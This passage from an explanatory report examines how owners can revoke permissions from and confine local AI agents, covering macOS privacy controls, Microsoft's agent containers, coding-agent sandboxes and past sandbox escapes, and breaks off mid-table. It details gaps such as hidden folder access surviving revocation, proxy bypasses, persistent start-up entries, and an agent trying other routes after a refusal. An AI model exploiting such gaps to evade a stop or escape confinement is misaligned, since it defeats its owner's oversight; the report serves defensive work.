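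If the user starts an agent with administrator rights, it also keeps those rights until its process ends, and any programs it starts will usually have them too.

### The macOS consent system

macOS has a consent system called TCC, short for Transparency, Consent and Control, which applies even to programs outside the App Sandbox. It covers certain folders, screen recording, control of other apps, and accessibility access, which lets a program operate the Mac's interface. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025), the protected locations include the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, removable and network drives, and Time Machine backups.

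In a series of articles in April 2026, Howard Oakley, the Mac developer who writes the website The Eclectic Light Company, traced these checks. According to *Privacy* (2026), when a program tries to list the files in Documents, a system process called sandboxd intercepts the request and consults TCC, which first looks for Full Disk Access, a permission that covers all the protected locations. If the program doesn't have that, TCC looks for permission for Documents specifically. If the user hasn't decided yet, macOS shows a dialog.

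A log that Oakley published shows sandboxd consulting TCC again on a later request, even after the user had approved access, so switching access off should block a program's next attempt to list the folder. It is less clear whether the program would also lose access to a file it already has open. The macOS kernel has around 300 points at which a security policy can allow or deny an operation, so it could check reads as well as opens, but Apple has published little about how these checks work.

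The folder permissions mainly restrict reading. Oakley found that his test app could save files in protected folders without TCC permission, as long as the user's account could write there. Network and removable drives were exceptions in later tests. Switching off an agent's access to Documents may therefore stop it from reading the files there but not from adding new ones.

In tests on macOS 26.4, Oakley found no control in the settings for an app's access to iCloud Drive or to other companies' cloud storage. The Terminal command `tccutil reset` can immediately clear TCC's decisions for an app, but resetting all of them also removes the app's other permissions.

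The Accessibility permission is especially important for agents because it lets them click and type in other apps. *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, includes tests of security software on pre-release versions of macOS 27. One developer found that a running process lost its trusted status when the permission was switched off and regained it when the permission was switched back on. Another developer, using an earlier beta, found that after the permission was switched off and on again, macOS reported the process as trusted but its accessibility calls failed. Neither developer reported that macOS ended the process.

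Some permission changes may not take effect until the app restarts. N-able's *macOS security settings*, a manual for remote-support software, tells users to quit and reopen the program when macOS prompts them to after they grant permissions such as screen recording. The manual doesn't cover withdrawing permissions, but quitting the app after switching one off is a sensible precaution.

The effects of revocation on a running program are roughly as follows:

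| System | Permission withdrawn | Effect on the running program |
|---|---|---|
| Android | Runtime permission | Android ends the process, but scheduled jobs can start it again |
| Android | Accessibility access | The accessibility service stops, and the rest of the app can continue |
| iOS | Camera, microphone, photos or contacts | iOS generally ends the app |
| iOS | Location | The app continues without new positions |
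| macOS | Access to a protected folder | macOS should refuse the next request to list it, but the effect on open files is unclear |
| macOS | Accessibility access | The process continues but loses control of other apps |
| Windows | Ordinary file permission | The program keeps files it has open, and Windows refuses new attempts to open them |

### Whose permission it is

On a phone, a permission belongs to an app, but on a Mac, an agent's permission may be listed in the settings under another app's name. TCC, the macOS permission system, traces a request back through the chain of programs that led to it and applies the permissions of the app it identifies as responsible. The Eclectic Light Company explains that for a command typed into Terminal, that app is Terminal.

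If a computer's owner gave Full Disk Access to Terminal years ago for an unrelated job, a coding agent launched from Terminal today can use it, and so can every script the agent runs there. The owner may look for the agent in the list of apps with Full Disk Access, not find it, and wrongly conclude that it has no access. To withdraw the access, they have to switch it off for Terminal, which also removes it from the commands they run there themselves. Starting the same agent from another terminal program or a code editor can give it different permissions.

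macOS lists background services separately, which complicates withdrawing permissions. OpenClaw's gateway normally runs outside Terminal, so withdrawing Terminal's access may leave the gateway's access in place. The gateway may also be listed under the name of the software that runs it, such as "node", so its owner has to know to look for that name. Helper programs normally use their parent app's permissions, but some have their own entries.

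An agent can also get access indirectly through an app it controls. The Automation permission in macOS lets one app send commands to another. An agent allowed to control Mail can have Mail fetch a message, which Mail does using its own access to its data. Apple requires the user's consent for accessibility and automation partly so that programs can't use them to get round other protections. Someone withdrawing an agent's access to files should therefore also check which apps it can control. Similarly, an Android app that performs a function for an agent uses its own permissions, regardless of which permissions the agent has lost.

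### When the settings show access as off but it is on

In April 2026, Oakley showed that a Mac app could read a protected folder while the privacy settings displayed its access as off. *Why you can't trust Privacy & Security* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026) describes the test, which used a small app called Insent on macOS 26.4. Insent can read a file from Documents either by choosing the file itself, which requires consent through TCC, or by showing the standard macOS dialog in which the user selects a folder.

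Oakley gave Insent permission to read Documents, quit the app, and switched the permission off. When he reopened Insent and it tried to choose a file itself, macOS correctly refused. He then selected Documents in the file dialog, and Insent read a file from it. After that, Insent could again choose and read files in Documents by itself, even though the settings still showed its access as off, and changing the switch had no effect.

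The access applied only to the folder he had selected. Selecting Desktop, for example, didn't give Insent access to Documents.

macOS treats selecting a folder in a dialog as a sign that the user wants the app to have it. In a follow-up article, Oakley proposed that macOS records this choice in a hidden attribute attached to the folder, and that the kernel's sandbox consults the attribute without involving TCC. The settings display only TCC's decisions, so they don't show the access and can't withdraw it. He concluded that this "isn't a bug" but a feature of how macOS handles access that the user has chosen to give. His explanation is an informed reconstruction, because Apple hasn't documented the mechanism in detail.

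The original post recommended resetting all of Insent's permissions with `tccutil` and then restarting the Mac. The follow-up suggests that the reset clears TCC's decisions, while the restart may invalidate the access recorded on the folder. But a commenter on *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, a post by another Mac developer, Tsai, reported that doing both didn't work. The commenter had to start the Mac from a different disk and delete the attribute from there. Tsai had assumed that such access lasted only until the app quit.

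This sequence of events may be uncommon for most apps. Oakley notes that apps tend to request access to Documents when they start, before the user has selected anything. Agent apps seem more exposed, because asking the owner to choose a working folder is a natural way to set up an agent. An owner who chose Documents and later switched off the agent's access could wrongly believe that the agent can no longer read it.

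Oakley calls the access apparently permanent, but he doesn't describe quitting and reopening Insent after selecting the folder, so his test doesn't establish that the access survives restarting the app. He first switched the permission off while Insent was closed, so the test also doesn't show how an ordinary withdrawal affects a running app. He warns that the behaviour isn't always consistent. Apple does not appear to have announced a fix, and macOS 27 uses the same kind of folder attribute more widely, to protect some apps' data.

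The settings list has also been wrong for other reasons. In *Binary executable requires Accessibility Permissions in Tahoe*, a developer describes a program that disappeared from the accessibility list on customers' Macs running macOS 26.1 but kept the permission. On the developer's own Mac, the program kept working even after the developer used a Terminal command to remove accessibility access from every app. A reply attributes this to a bug affecting many of the privacy settings in that version.

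### What changed in macOS 27

According to Apple's release notes for macOS 27, which Tsai (2026) quoted in June, programs can no longer directly access the database in which TCC keeps a user's decisions. According to a comment quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, Apple moved the database to a protected location, so an attacker with Full Disk Access can't edit the user's privacy settings. In Anderson's terms, this makes the mechanism more tamper-proof, which matters if the owner wants to withdraw permissions from an agent that has Full Disk Access.

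The other change applies when an app tries to read the private data container of another developer's app. macOS used to ask the user for permission. macOS 27 denies the request by default without asking, but the user can allow it in the privacy settings. Apps from the same developer can still share data. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) quotes Apple's note that XProtect, the Mac's built-in malware protection, may also restrict access to app data that malware often targets. Tsai also quotes a user who found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, so an agent running in Terminal presumably couldn't either.

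These refusals can be hard to recognise. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* explains that a program can receive a normal-looking address for a container and fail only when it tries to read the container, with an error that can look like a missing file. A harness might pass that error to the model, which might then search for the file elsewhere. The article also says that Apple's stopgap for programs without an app's usual identifier is to give them Full Disk Access temporarily. Many command-line tools lack this identifier, and someone has to remember to withdraw their access afterwards.

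Companies used to be able to grant software Accessibility access on employees' Macs through a configuration profile, without asking the employee. Apple's *WWDC26 app management updates* says macOS 27 removes that option. An employer can instead have the Mac show a single prompt for all the permissions an app needs, with "Allow" preselected, but the employee can decline. In *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer quotes documentation that also says profiles can no longer grant this access in macOS 27.0.

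One team in the forum thread found that a beta accepted the old profile but ignored its accessibility setting, while others found that the setting still worked. An Apple engineer confirmed that letting users switch the permission off was deliberate, saying, "We really want the user to be in control here." But one developer found that users couldn't switch it off when a profile had granted it to a command-line program, which looked like a bug. Many agents are command-line programs, so an employee might need an administrator to withdraw the access.

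During the betas, Apple also replaced the Accessibility setting with a broader one called Device Control and Data Access. In the forum thread *new popups to manage macos 27 beta 5 device control* (2026), a Mac administrator was still asking in mid-September, after the general release, how to configure it. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes a description of the setting in macOS 27.2 as a single switch that can let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app.

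Apple is now dividing up that access. In October, it announced tighter controls on Full Disk Access, citing AI agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*). In November, the second beta of macOS 27.3 split Device Control and Data Access into Accessibility, meant for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, meant for automation. With the latter, a user can let an agent control Mail but not Messages. Users can also make an app ask each time, and an indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). The indicator could help someone notice that an agent is still operating other apps after it has supposedly stopped.

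When an app asks for Full Disk Access in this beta, the default is to select particular folders instead. A later beta added Private Folders, which lets apps request specific sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The prompt can also show users how many emails they would expose (AppleInsider, 2026, *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk*).

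Narrower permissions are more practical to withdraw, because the owner can cut off an agent's access to one app or folder without breaking its other functions. However, permissions granted before the update stay in effect, so an agent that already had Full Disk Access keeps it until the owner revokes that access.

*Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes several remaining problems. There is no read-only option, so an owner can't let an agent read a folder without also letting it change the files. Several copies of the same app can appear in the Full Disk Access list with no way to tell them apart, and removing one removes them all. Tsai's customers also report that some apps don't appear in the list after being added. Resetting TCC often doesn't fix this, and a few users have had to reinstall macOS. These reports come from one developer's support cases, so they don't show how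 common the problem is.

### Using revocation as part of a stop

On a desktop computer, withdrawing a permission doesn't by itself meet any of the first three stop conditions. A process that has lost access to Documents can still calculate, use the internet and work in other folders. An agent that is refused a request may try another route, as in Li and colleagues' tests of Gemini CLI. Withdrawing a permission also leaves start-up entries and schedules in place. Phones come closer to meeting the conditions when they end the app on withdrawal, but on Android the app's scheduled jobs can restart it.

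Revoking permissions helps most with the fourth condition, and only for access that the operating system controls. If the mailbox agent reads mail through Apple's Mail app, withdrawing its permission to control Mail stops it from reading mail that way. If it logs in to the mail provider with its own token, the Mac's privacy settings do not affect that login. macOS also has no general privacy switch for internet access. Tsai uses a separate firewall program, Little Snitch, to block most apps from the network.

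If the agent is doing damage, its owner should kill it first, because finding the right entry in the settings takes time. The owner can then withdraw its permissions and those of any terminal or helper it used. After that, the owner can kill any copy that has restarted in the meantime, which closes any files it opened before the withdrawal. When the situation is less urgent, the owner can withdraw the permissions before killing the agent, so that any restarted copy begins without them.

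## Confining the agent before it starts

If an owner starts withdrawing permissions only after something has gone wrong, the agent can keep acting in the meantime. Limits set before the agent starts reduce what it can do before anyone reacts. Some kinds of limit also keep everything the agent starts inside one unit that the owner can end as a whole.

Limiting an agent's access and keeping track of its processes may require separate mechanisms. A sandbox can keep a script from writing outside one folder, but the owner may still have no way to find that script after it detaches from the harness. A Linux control group keeps processes together so that they can all be killed at once, but it doesn't restrict which files they can open.

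The main options, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Limit | Who enforces it | What the owner can end as a unit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside a tool | The harness | Nothing | Approval prompts |
| Process sandbox | The operating system | Depends on the mechanism | Blocked commands |
| Separate account and session | The operating system | Every process under that account | Sharing folders one by one |
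| Virtual machine | A hypervisor, which keeps virtual machines apart | Everything in the machine | Memory and start-up time |
| Separate computer | The hardware | Everything on the computer | Buying and maintaining it |

The order is only a rough guide, because protection depends heavily on what the owner shares with the agent. A virtual machine that can write to the owner's whole home folder protects those files less than a process sandbox confined to one project does.

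### Checks inside individual tools

Many harnesses check a tool call before running it. For example, the file tool might refuse to write outside the project folder, or the harness might ask the user to approve each shell command. Li and colleagues found that such checks apply to individual tools and not to the process, so a check in one tool does not restrict another.

Once a shell command has passed its check, it runs with the full access of the user's account. Handing the work to a helper agent didn't narrow this access in Li and colleagues' experiments, because the helpers inherited the parent agent's permissions.

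Tool checks take almost no computing time, but approval prompts take the user's attention. Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands may not read the next one closely.

### Sandboxes around a process

In a process sandbox, the kernel applies limits to a process and to every program it starts. A script that the agent writes and runs from a sandboxed shell therefore has the same limits as the shell and can't lift them.

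On macOS, Seatbelt confines a program according to a profile, which lists the operations the kernel should allow or deny. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) examines the profiles generated by Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for sandboxing agents on several operating systems. Each profile starts by denying everything and then allows specific operations. The rules that block forbidden folders come last, because later rules override earlier ones.

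Linux has several mechanisms, and products often combine them:

- Landlock lets a process give up access to files, and on newer kernels to some network connections, for itself and any process it starts later. Files it already has open stay open.
- Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. It can block the calls that open network connections, but it can't tell one file name from another.
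- Bubblewrap is a tool that uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the system. A folder can be read-only in that view, or missing from it.

These mechanisms differ in how much they help stop an agent. Suppose the coding agent repairing a web application again starts a detached server, this time from a sandboxed shell. If the sandbox uses only Seatbelt, or Landlock and seccomp, killing the harness leaves the server running. The server still can't write outside the project folder, which limits the damage, but the owner has to find it and stop it separately.

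Bubblewrap can give the processes their own process namespace. When the first process in that namespace ends, the kernel kills all the others, including the detached server. Killing the harness has the same effect only if its developer used a bubblewrap option that ends the sandbox when its parent ends.

Process sandboxes often leave many files readable. In the June 2026 code that Holmwood examined, MXC's bubblewrap sandbox made the whole disk readable, then made some folders writable and covered the forbidden ones with empty folders. A script could therefore read private keys in the user's home folder unless someone had listed that folder as forbidden. If the sandbox also allowed network access, the script could send the keys elsewhere.

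Limiting an agent to a few websites is harder than cutting it off completely. In June, MXC filtered by site on Linux through a proxy, a program that passes on network requests, and a program that ignored the proxy could avoid the filter. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a software user's published notes, the October documentation described traffic on Linux and macOS as confined to the proxy, so a program that bypassed it could reach nothing. Seatbelt itself can't filter by site name, but the notes quote Willison's observation that Anthropic's sandbox software, which uses the same macOS features, supports lists of allowed sites.

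A process sandbox barely slows an agent down, but it inconveniences users by blocking legitimate work, such as installing a package when the network is off. Users then tend to add exceptions or switch the sandbox off, as the reply on Cursor's forum recommended.

### A separate account and session

Running the agent under its own user account gives a desktop something like the separation between apps on Android. The agent can't read the owner's private files, and the owner can end all the account's processes at once, including detached ones, though this normally requires administrator rights.

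Most of the agent's start-up entries also belong to its own account, so they are easier to find. A separate session gives the agent its own desktop and clipboard, so it can click and type without touching the owner's windows.

Microsoft adopted this approach for Windows in October 2025. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes agent accounts, which are standard accounts without administrator rights, and agent workspace, a contained environment where an agent has its own desktop. The first agent to use them was Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks, types and scrolls through apps. The workspace was off by default, and Windows created the agent account only after the user turned it on. The user could watch the agent, take over from it and withdraw its access.

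Microsoft's stated principle was that an agent gets access only to what the user explicitly grants. But the preview gave Copilot Actions access to common folders such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, along with anything open to every account on the computer. For many people, those folders hold most of their personal files. An exported mailbox saved in Documents would have been open to the agent from the start.

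A month later, the workspace was in private preview with the same folders available, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025). By then, administrators could also turn workspaces on or off through company policy.

### Virtual machines and separate computers

A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* describes a mode that runs each container in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent with administrator rights inside the virtual machine therefore controls only that machine's kernel, unless it finds a flaw that lets it escape.

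Turning off a virtual machine ends everything in it, including detached servers, service managers and scheduled jobs, so the owner doesn't have to find each process. Turning it on again runs its start-up entries again, so to stop the agent for good, the owner has to delete the machine or restore a copy saved before the agent ran. The owner also has to check that nothing on the real computer starts the machine automatically.

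Shared folders are the main gap. If the agent can write to a folder on the real computer, its changes take effect at once and remain after the virtual machine is gone. Some systems give the agent a copy instead. NanVix, an experimental option in MXC, copies the files in and copies the changed ones back only after the program exits normally.

Suppose a script is sorting 300 exported messages and reaches its time limit after 40. If it was working in a live shared folder, those 40 messages have already moved. NanVix copies nothing back from a run that times out, so the folder isn't left partly sorted, but the work on those 40 messages is lost.

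A full virtual machine can need several gigabytes of memory and may take a while to start. NanVix is a micro-virtual machine, a stripped-down virtual machine meant to start quickly. According to the notes on MXC, its documentation says NanVix starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 megabytes of memory. The quick start depends on a saved snapshot that exists only on Windows, so on Linux the machine boots from scratch each time.

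In June, MXC's option based on Windows Sandbox, a disposable copy of Windows, reused the same virtual machine for successive runs, so files or settings left by one script could affect the next. Its clean-up also ended programs by name across the whole computer, so stopping one agent's sandbox could have closed another program with the same name.

A separate computer isolates an agent more strongly than any other local option. It shares no memory or disk with the owner's main machine, and cutting its power stops everything running on it. It is also the most expensive and least convenient option, since the owner has to maintain it, move files to it and be able to reach it quickly.

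Running the agent on a separate Mac mini didn't protect Yue's inbox, because the agent had access to her mail account. A spare computer on the home network may also be able to reach shared drives and other devices, unless the owner puts it on a separate network.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced MXC in June as a single way for developers to use several of these options. A developer writes a policy that lists the files, network destinations and other resources a program may use. MXC selects a type of container and translates the policy into limits the operating system enforces.

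*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's October announcement, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent can change the site's code and read the live server's configuration, but it can't change that configuration, even if the model's output calls for it. The policy that sets these limits is outside the agent's control because "an agent cannot be its own security authority." This is close to Anderson's tamper-proof requirement.

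#### Process isolation

The default on Windows is process isolation, which uses a type of sandbox called an app container. Holmwood traced how the June version started a program by the older, manual method:

1. MXC creates an identity for the container and attaches a list of permitted kinds of access.
2. It creates the process in a suspended state, with a fresh set of environment variables.
3. It puts the process in a job object that can restrict the clipboard, simulated typing and other parts of the interface.
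4. It lets the process run.

All the limits are therefore in place before the program runs its first instruction. Because the script gets a fresh environment, it doesn't inherit any secret keys stored in the harness's environment variables. Holmwood describes the job object only as a way to restrict the interface. A developer who also wants the job object to end all its processes when the harness stops would have to configure it to do so.

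Ending the sandbox could leave the agent's file permissions in place. On versions of Windows without a newer sandbox function, MXC granted access by editing the permissions on the user's actual files and reversed the edits afterwards. A forced kill can skip the reversal, so MXC kept a record and removed any remaining permissions the next time it started. Until then, a new container with the same name would have the same identity and could presumably use the old access. The fourth stop condition, that the agent's access has lapsed, might not hold until after that clean-up.

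Process isolation is fast enough for a coding agent that runs many short commands, and GitHub's Copilot CLI adopted it. A developer can also limit how long a command runs. In a sample from CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026), a command can read one folder, has no network access and can run for at most 30 seconds, so a runaway script would stop even with nobody watching.

#### Session isolation

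MXC's session isolation runs the agent under a separate account. Windows creates the account, MXC shares the chosen folders with it, and the agent runs in its own session. At the end, MXC stops the session and removes the account. This should end the agent's processes together and leave no account for them to restart under, but any changes to files in the shared folders remain.

By default, the agent's account can't use the owner's profile, encrypted secrets or login. The account's exact privileges were unclear in June because they depended on a Windows component that Microsoft hadn't yet released. Sharing a folder gave the agent access to everything inside it. The developers added a filter that ignored requests to share a whole drive or the main system folders. The code's comments describe this filter as an emergency measure.

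Microsoft recommends session isolation for long-running work, but the first release supported only non-interactive sessions, so it didn't suit an agent that has to click through apps on a desktop.

#### Micro-virtual machines and Linux containers

In June, Microsoft listed micro-virtual machines as a future addition for riskier work, such as running unknown code or handling sensitive data. Early versions were already in the source code, behind a switch for experimental features. They were still experimental in October, according to CodeReport Global.

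The June list also included Linux containers, which run through WSL. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* that Microsoft released WSL containers in September, and that employers can disable them or limit where the containers' software comes from.

#### Whether MXC is a security boundary

With the June preview, Microsoft warned on the project's page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive. A developer could use MXC to limit accidents but had no assurance that it would contain an agent following an attacker's instructions.

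According to the notes on MXC, Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October 2026 and released the first stable version the next day. The notes report that no container type changed when the warning was removed, and they recommend still treating MXC as a guardrail. GitHub's documentation similarly calls the Copilot sandbox a lighter form of isolation.

Removing a warning is also weaker than promising to fix any escape from confinement as a security flaw. Microsoft made that kind of promise for agent workspace in 2025, when it said it would defend the boundaries the workspace was built on.

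MXC's size makes it hard to check. In an online discussion, one programmer counted about 350,000 lines of code, though another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Even without those, MXC is roughly on the scale of the Honeywell system that Anderson's panel rejected as too large to analyse completely. The comparison is loose, because lines of code aren't instructions and the operating system does much of MXC's enforcement. The operating system would also need checking, and it is far larger than MXC.

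Employers are getting more control over whether agents use these limits. At a conference in November, Microsoft announced that administrators could find 60 types of local agent on Windows devices, including Claude Code and Codex. They could restrict unapproved agents through MXC and Microsoft's device-management service, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026).

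### Codex CLI, Claude Code and Claude Cowork

Codex CLI and Claude Code confine individual commands, while Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs in a virtual machine. Holmwood describes the set-ups of Codex CLI and Cowork as of June 2026. Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025 as an opt-in feature.

| Product | Confinement | What it covers | What the owner can end as a unit |
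|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Seatbelt on macOS, Landlock and seccomp on Linux | Shell commands, but not tools from MCP servers | These mechanisms provide no such unit |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Shell commands and the programs they start | On Linux, potentially the processes of one command |
| Claude Cowork | A Linux virtual machine, with seccomp and a list of allowed sites | The agent and the programs it runs in the machine | The whole virtual machine |

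In Codex CLI and Claude Code, the harness runs outside the sandbox, so ending a sandboxed command doesn't end the agent's loop. The owner has to stop the harness as well.

Shutting down Cowork's virtual machine should end both the agent and its scripts, but changes to any folder the user has shared will remain. Closing the window may not shut the machine down. The arrangement is also less convenient for developers, because programs installed on the real computer aren't automatically available in the Linux virtual machine.

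On Windows, OpenAI was working with Microsoft in June to combine Codex with MXC. A commenter in the October discussion wrote that Codex already used MXC, but this is unconfirmed.

### What to put inside the boundary

A developer can put just the model's generated code in a container, the code and the tools, or the whole agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes running the agent in the user's session, while its tool calls can run in containers. This lets the agent work closely with the user's apps, but if the containers are stopped, the harness is still running and can start new ones.

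Running the harness inside the confined environment makes the stop more complete. OpenClaw's gateway could run this way on Windows by June. Its start-up entry may still be outside that environment, so the owner would have to disable it too.

A harness inside the boundary needs a way to reach its model and the user's accounts. If the owner copies the credentials in, any script running beside the harness may be able to read them. Li and colleagues point out that a sandbox limits the agent's authority at its edge but doesn't create different levels of authority inside. A script planted by a malicious email could therefore have the same access as one that sorts newsletters.

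A developer can avoid this by keeping the credentials in a small program outside the boundary, which makes approved requests on the agent's behalf. Ending that program cuts off the agent's access to those accounts, even if part of the agent is still running. This design takes more work to build, and the program has to check each request, because otherwise a script could misuse an account without ever seeing the password.

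A local container cannot control what a valid login permits on someone else's server. If the mailbox agent has permission to delete mail, the mail provider sees the same requests whether the agent runs as an unrestricted process or inside a virtual machine. Access to several services can add risk. Microsoft (2026) warns that when one agent can reach someone's mail, documents, support tickets and source code, each kind of access may seem harmless by itself, yet the agent may be able to combine them in ways nobody approved.

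The owner can reduce this exposure by giving the agent its own credentials with only the access it needs. An agent that suggests which newsletters to archive needs to read mail but not delete or send it. Separate credentials also make the agent easier to stop, because the owner can revoke them without losing their own access to the mailbox.

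## How sandboxes have failed, and what an escape does to a stop

Every common type of sandbox, from browser sandboxes to virtual machines, has had flaws that let programs escape. After an escape, shutting down the sandbox may leave part of the agent's work running elsewhere on the computer.

### Flaws, loose settings and exceptions

People use "sandbox escape" for several problems that need different repairs. In the strict sense, it means the owner set sensible limits, but the software that should have enforced them had a flaw and failed. The developer has to fix the flaw, and the owner has to install the update.

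A boundary can also work as configured and still allow too much. Under MXC's permissive bubblewrap settings, for example, a script that read private keys would have broken no rule. No security update would have stopped it, so someone had to tighten the policy.

Users and programs also grant exceptions to the sandbox. A user might turn on network access so that a coding agent can install a package, then forget to turn it off. Some exceptions come with the product, such as the MCP tools that Codex runs outside its sandbox.

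These cases can look the same. If a mail script sends a private key to an unknown website, the kernel may have failed to block it, the policy may never have forbidden it, or the owner may have approved it earlier. Installing an update helps only if the software was at fault.

### Browsers

Browsers run the code in each web page inside a sandbox with very little access to the computer. When an agent browses the web, this sandbox protects the computer from the pages but doesn't confine the agent, whose harness runs outside it.

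In mid-March 2025, the security company Kaspersky (2025) detected attackers getting out of Chrome's sandbox on the computers of people who had clicked a link in an email. The targets were media outlets, universities and government bodies in Russia. The Record describes the flaw as a logical error in how Chrome's sandbox worked with Windows. The attackers first needed at least one other flaw to run code in the browser, and Kaspersky never recovered that part of the attack. Google released a fix for the escape on 25 March.

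Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* links the attackers' tools to spyware that could record keystrokes in the background and steal documents. Closing Chrome would not by itself stop such a program. Firefox's developers later found a related flaw in their own browser.

Some browser attacks stay inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Google patches Chrome vulnerability with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-2441)* (2026) covers a flaw that a researcher reported on 11 February 2026 and Google fixed two days later. Attack code for it was already circulating, but it ran inside the sandbox, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the rest of the computer.

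By June 2026, Google had patched its fifth Chrome "zero-day" of the year, a flaw that attackers could use before a fix existed. Google warned that the update might take days or weeks to reach everyone, according to Windows Report's *Google Patches Fifth Chrome Zero-Day of 2026 as Active Exploits Target Users* (2026).

### Phones

In 2021, an attack called FORCEDENTRY took over iPhones through a message that the victim didn't have to open. Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) found it on a Saudi activist's phone and, in *FORCEDENTRY*, traced it to NSO Group, a company that sells spyware to governments. The attack began by exploiting a memory error in Apple's code for displaying images, which gave it control only inside a sandbox.

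Beer and Groß (2022), of Google's Project Zero, analysed how the attack then escaped the sandbox. The escape used only logic errors, in which a system process outside the sandbox accepted data that it should have rejected, so Apple's protections against memory errors made no difference. After the escape, the attack's code was running in a different process, so closing the Messages app would not have stopped it.

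The researchers believe the attack had been in use since at least February 2021. They sent their evidence to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 14.8 and iPadOS 14.8* lists a separate fix for the sandbox flaw, which attackers may also have used. Apple added that entry only in May 2022, so for eight months readers could not tell from the notes that the update also closed a sandbox escape. iOS 15.1 later restricted the system feature that the escape relied on.

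A security fix protects only the phones that have installed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* reports signs that NSO's Pegasus spyware infected a phone in December 2025 and January 2026. The investigators believed that Apple's iOS 18.4.1 update had already fixed the flaw the spyware used, so the phone was probably running older software.

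An extra layer of defense can help before a fix exists. Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) describes another NSO attack on iPhones, which the researchers believed Apple's Lockdown Mode would block. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that turns off features attackers often target, but it makes the phone less convenient to use.

### Containers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network, but they share the host computer's kernel. runC is the program that starts containers for Docker and several other products. Help Net Security's *RunC container escape flaw enables root access to host system* explains that a flaw found in 2019 let code in a container overwrite runC on the host and gain administrator rights there. Deleting the container afterwards would not have repaired runC.

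Two researchers reported this flaw before any known attack. Red Hat, a Linux company, was tracking it by 10 January, according to its *CVE-2019-5736 runc* (2019). Sarai announced the patch in *CVE-2019-5736* (2019) on 11 February, at least a month after the report. The maintainers planned to wait another week before releasing code that demonstrated the attack, which gave administrators some time to update.

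On 31 January 2024, runC's developers fixed another flaw that let processes escape a container. When runC started a container, it could leave open a reference to the host computer's files, and a process inside could use it to reach files that the container was supposed to hide. A researcher at the security company Snyk had found the flaw, and no attacks were publicly known at the time.

On a Mac or Windows computer, Linux containers usually run inside a virtual machine. Escaping through either flaw would normally have given access only to that virtual machine and any folders shared with it.

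### Virtual machines

In May 2015, the security company CrowdStrike disclosed VENOM, a memory error in software that imitates a floppy disk drive. The faulty code dated from 2004 and was part of QEMU, which several virtual machine products used. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could use the error to crash that machine, or possibly to run code on the computer hosting it. In some products, the faulty code stayed active even if the owner had disabled the virtual floppy drive.

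CrowdStrike knew of no attacks that used the flaw, and developers released fixes about two weeks after the company reported it to them. VENOM is old, but virtual machines still have the weakness it exposed, because their boundary includes the code for every device they imitate, even devices nobody uses.

Micro-virtual machines emulate far fewer devices than conventional virtual machines. When Microsoft explained its plans for them, it noted that research shows language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes.

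### Coding agents

Companies that make coding agents have also disclosed flaws in their sandboxes. In September 2025, OpenAI fixed one in Codex CLI. The model's output could influence which folder the sandbox treated as writable, so commands could change files outside the user's project. The kernel enforced the limits the harness gave it, but those limits were wrong. The separate block on network access still worked, so a script could damage those files but not send them anywhere.

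In early 2026, Anthropic disclosed a flaw in Claude Code's Linux sandbox that left a settings file unprotected in some circumstances. Code in the sandbox could write commands to that file, and Claude Code would run them outside the sandbox the next time it started. Ending every process would not remove the commands, so an owner who believed the problem was over could trigger them by opening Claude Code again.

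Both companies fixed these flaws in updates. Such disclosures show that an escape was possible, but they are not evidence that an agent made one.

### What ending the sandbox leaves behind

Suppose a script escapes the coding agent's sandbox at 10:00. By 10:05, it has started a process outside the sandbox, added a start-up entry to the user's account, and copied the owner's mail token to a remote server. The owner then ends the sandbox.

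The original script ends, along with everything still inside the sandbox. The outside process keeps running, so the second stop condition fails. The start-up entry can launch something at the next login, so the third fails too. The mail token still works, and because the copy is on another server, someone could use it even if the laptop never starts again.

All of this can happen without a flaw in the boundary. If the owner had let the script write to the folder that holds start-up entries, the script could have added one without escaping.

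Code that gets past one limit may still be subject to others. A Linux process that gets around a limit on files normally stays in the same control group, so `cgroup.kill` still ends it. A Windows process that gets past its app container's file rules may still belong to a job object. But code with administrator rights can move processes between control groups or alter the tools that list processes.

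What still works depends on how far the code got:

| Where the code is now | What ending the sandbox misses | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
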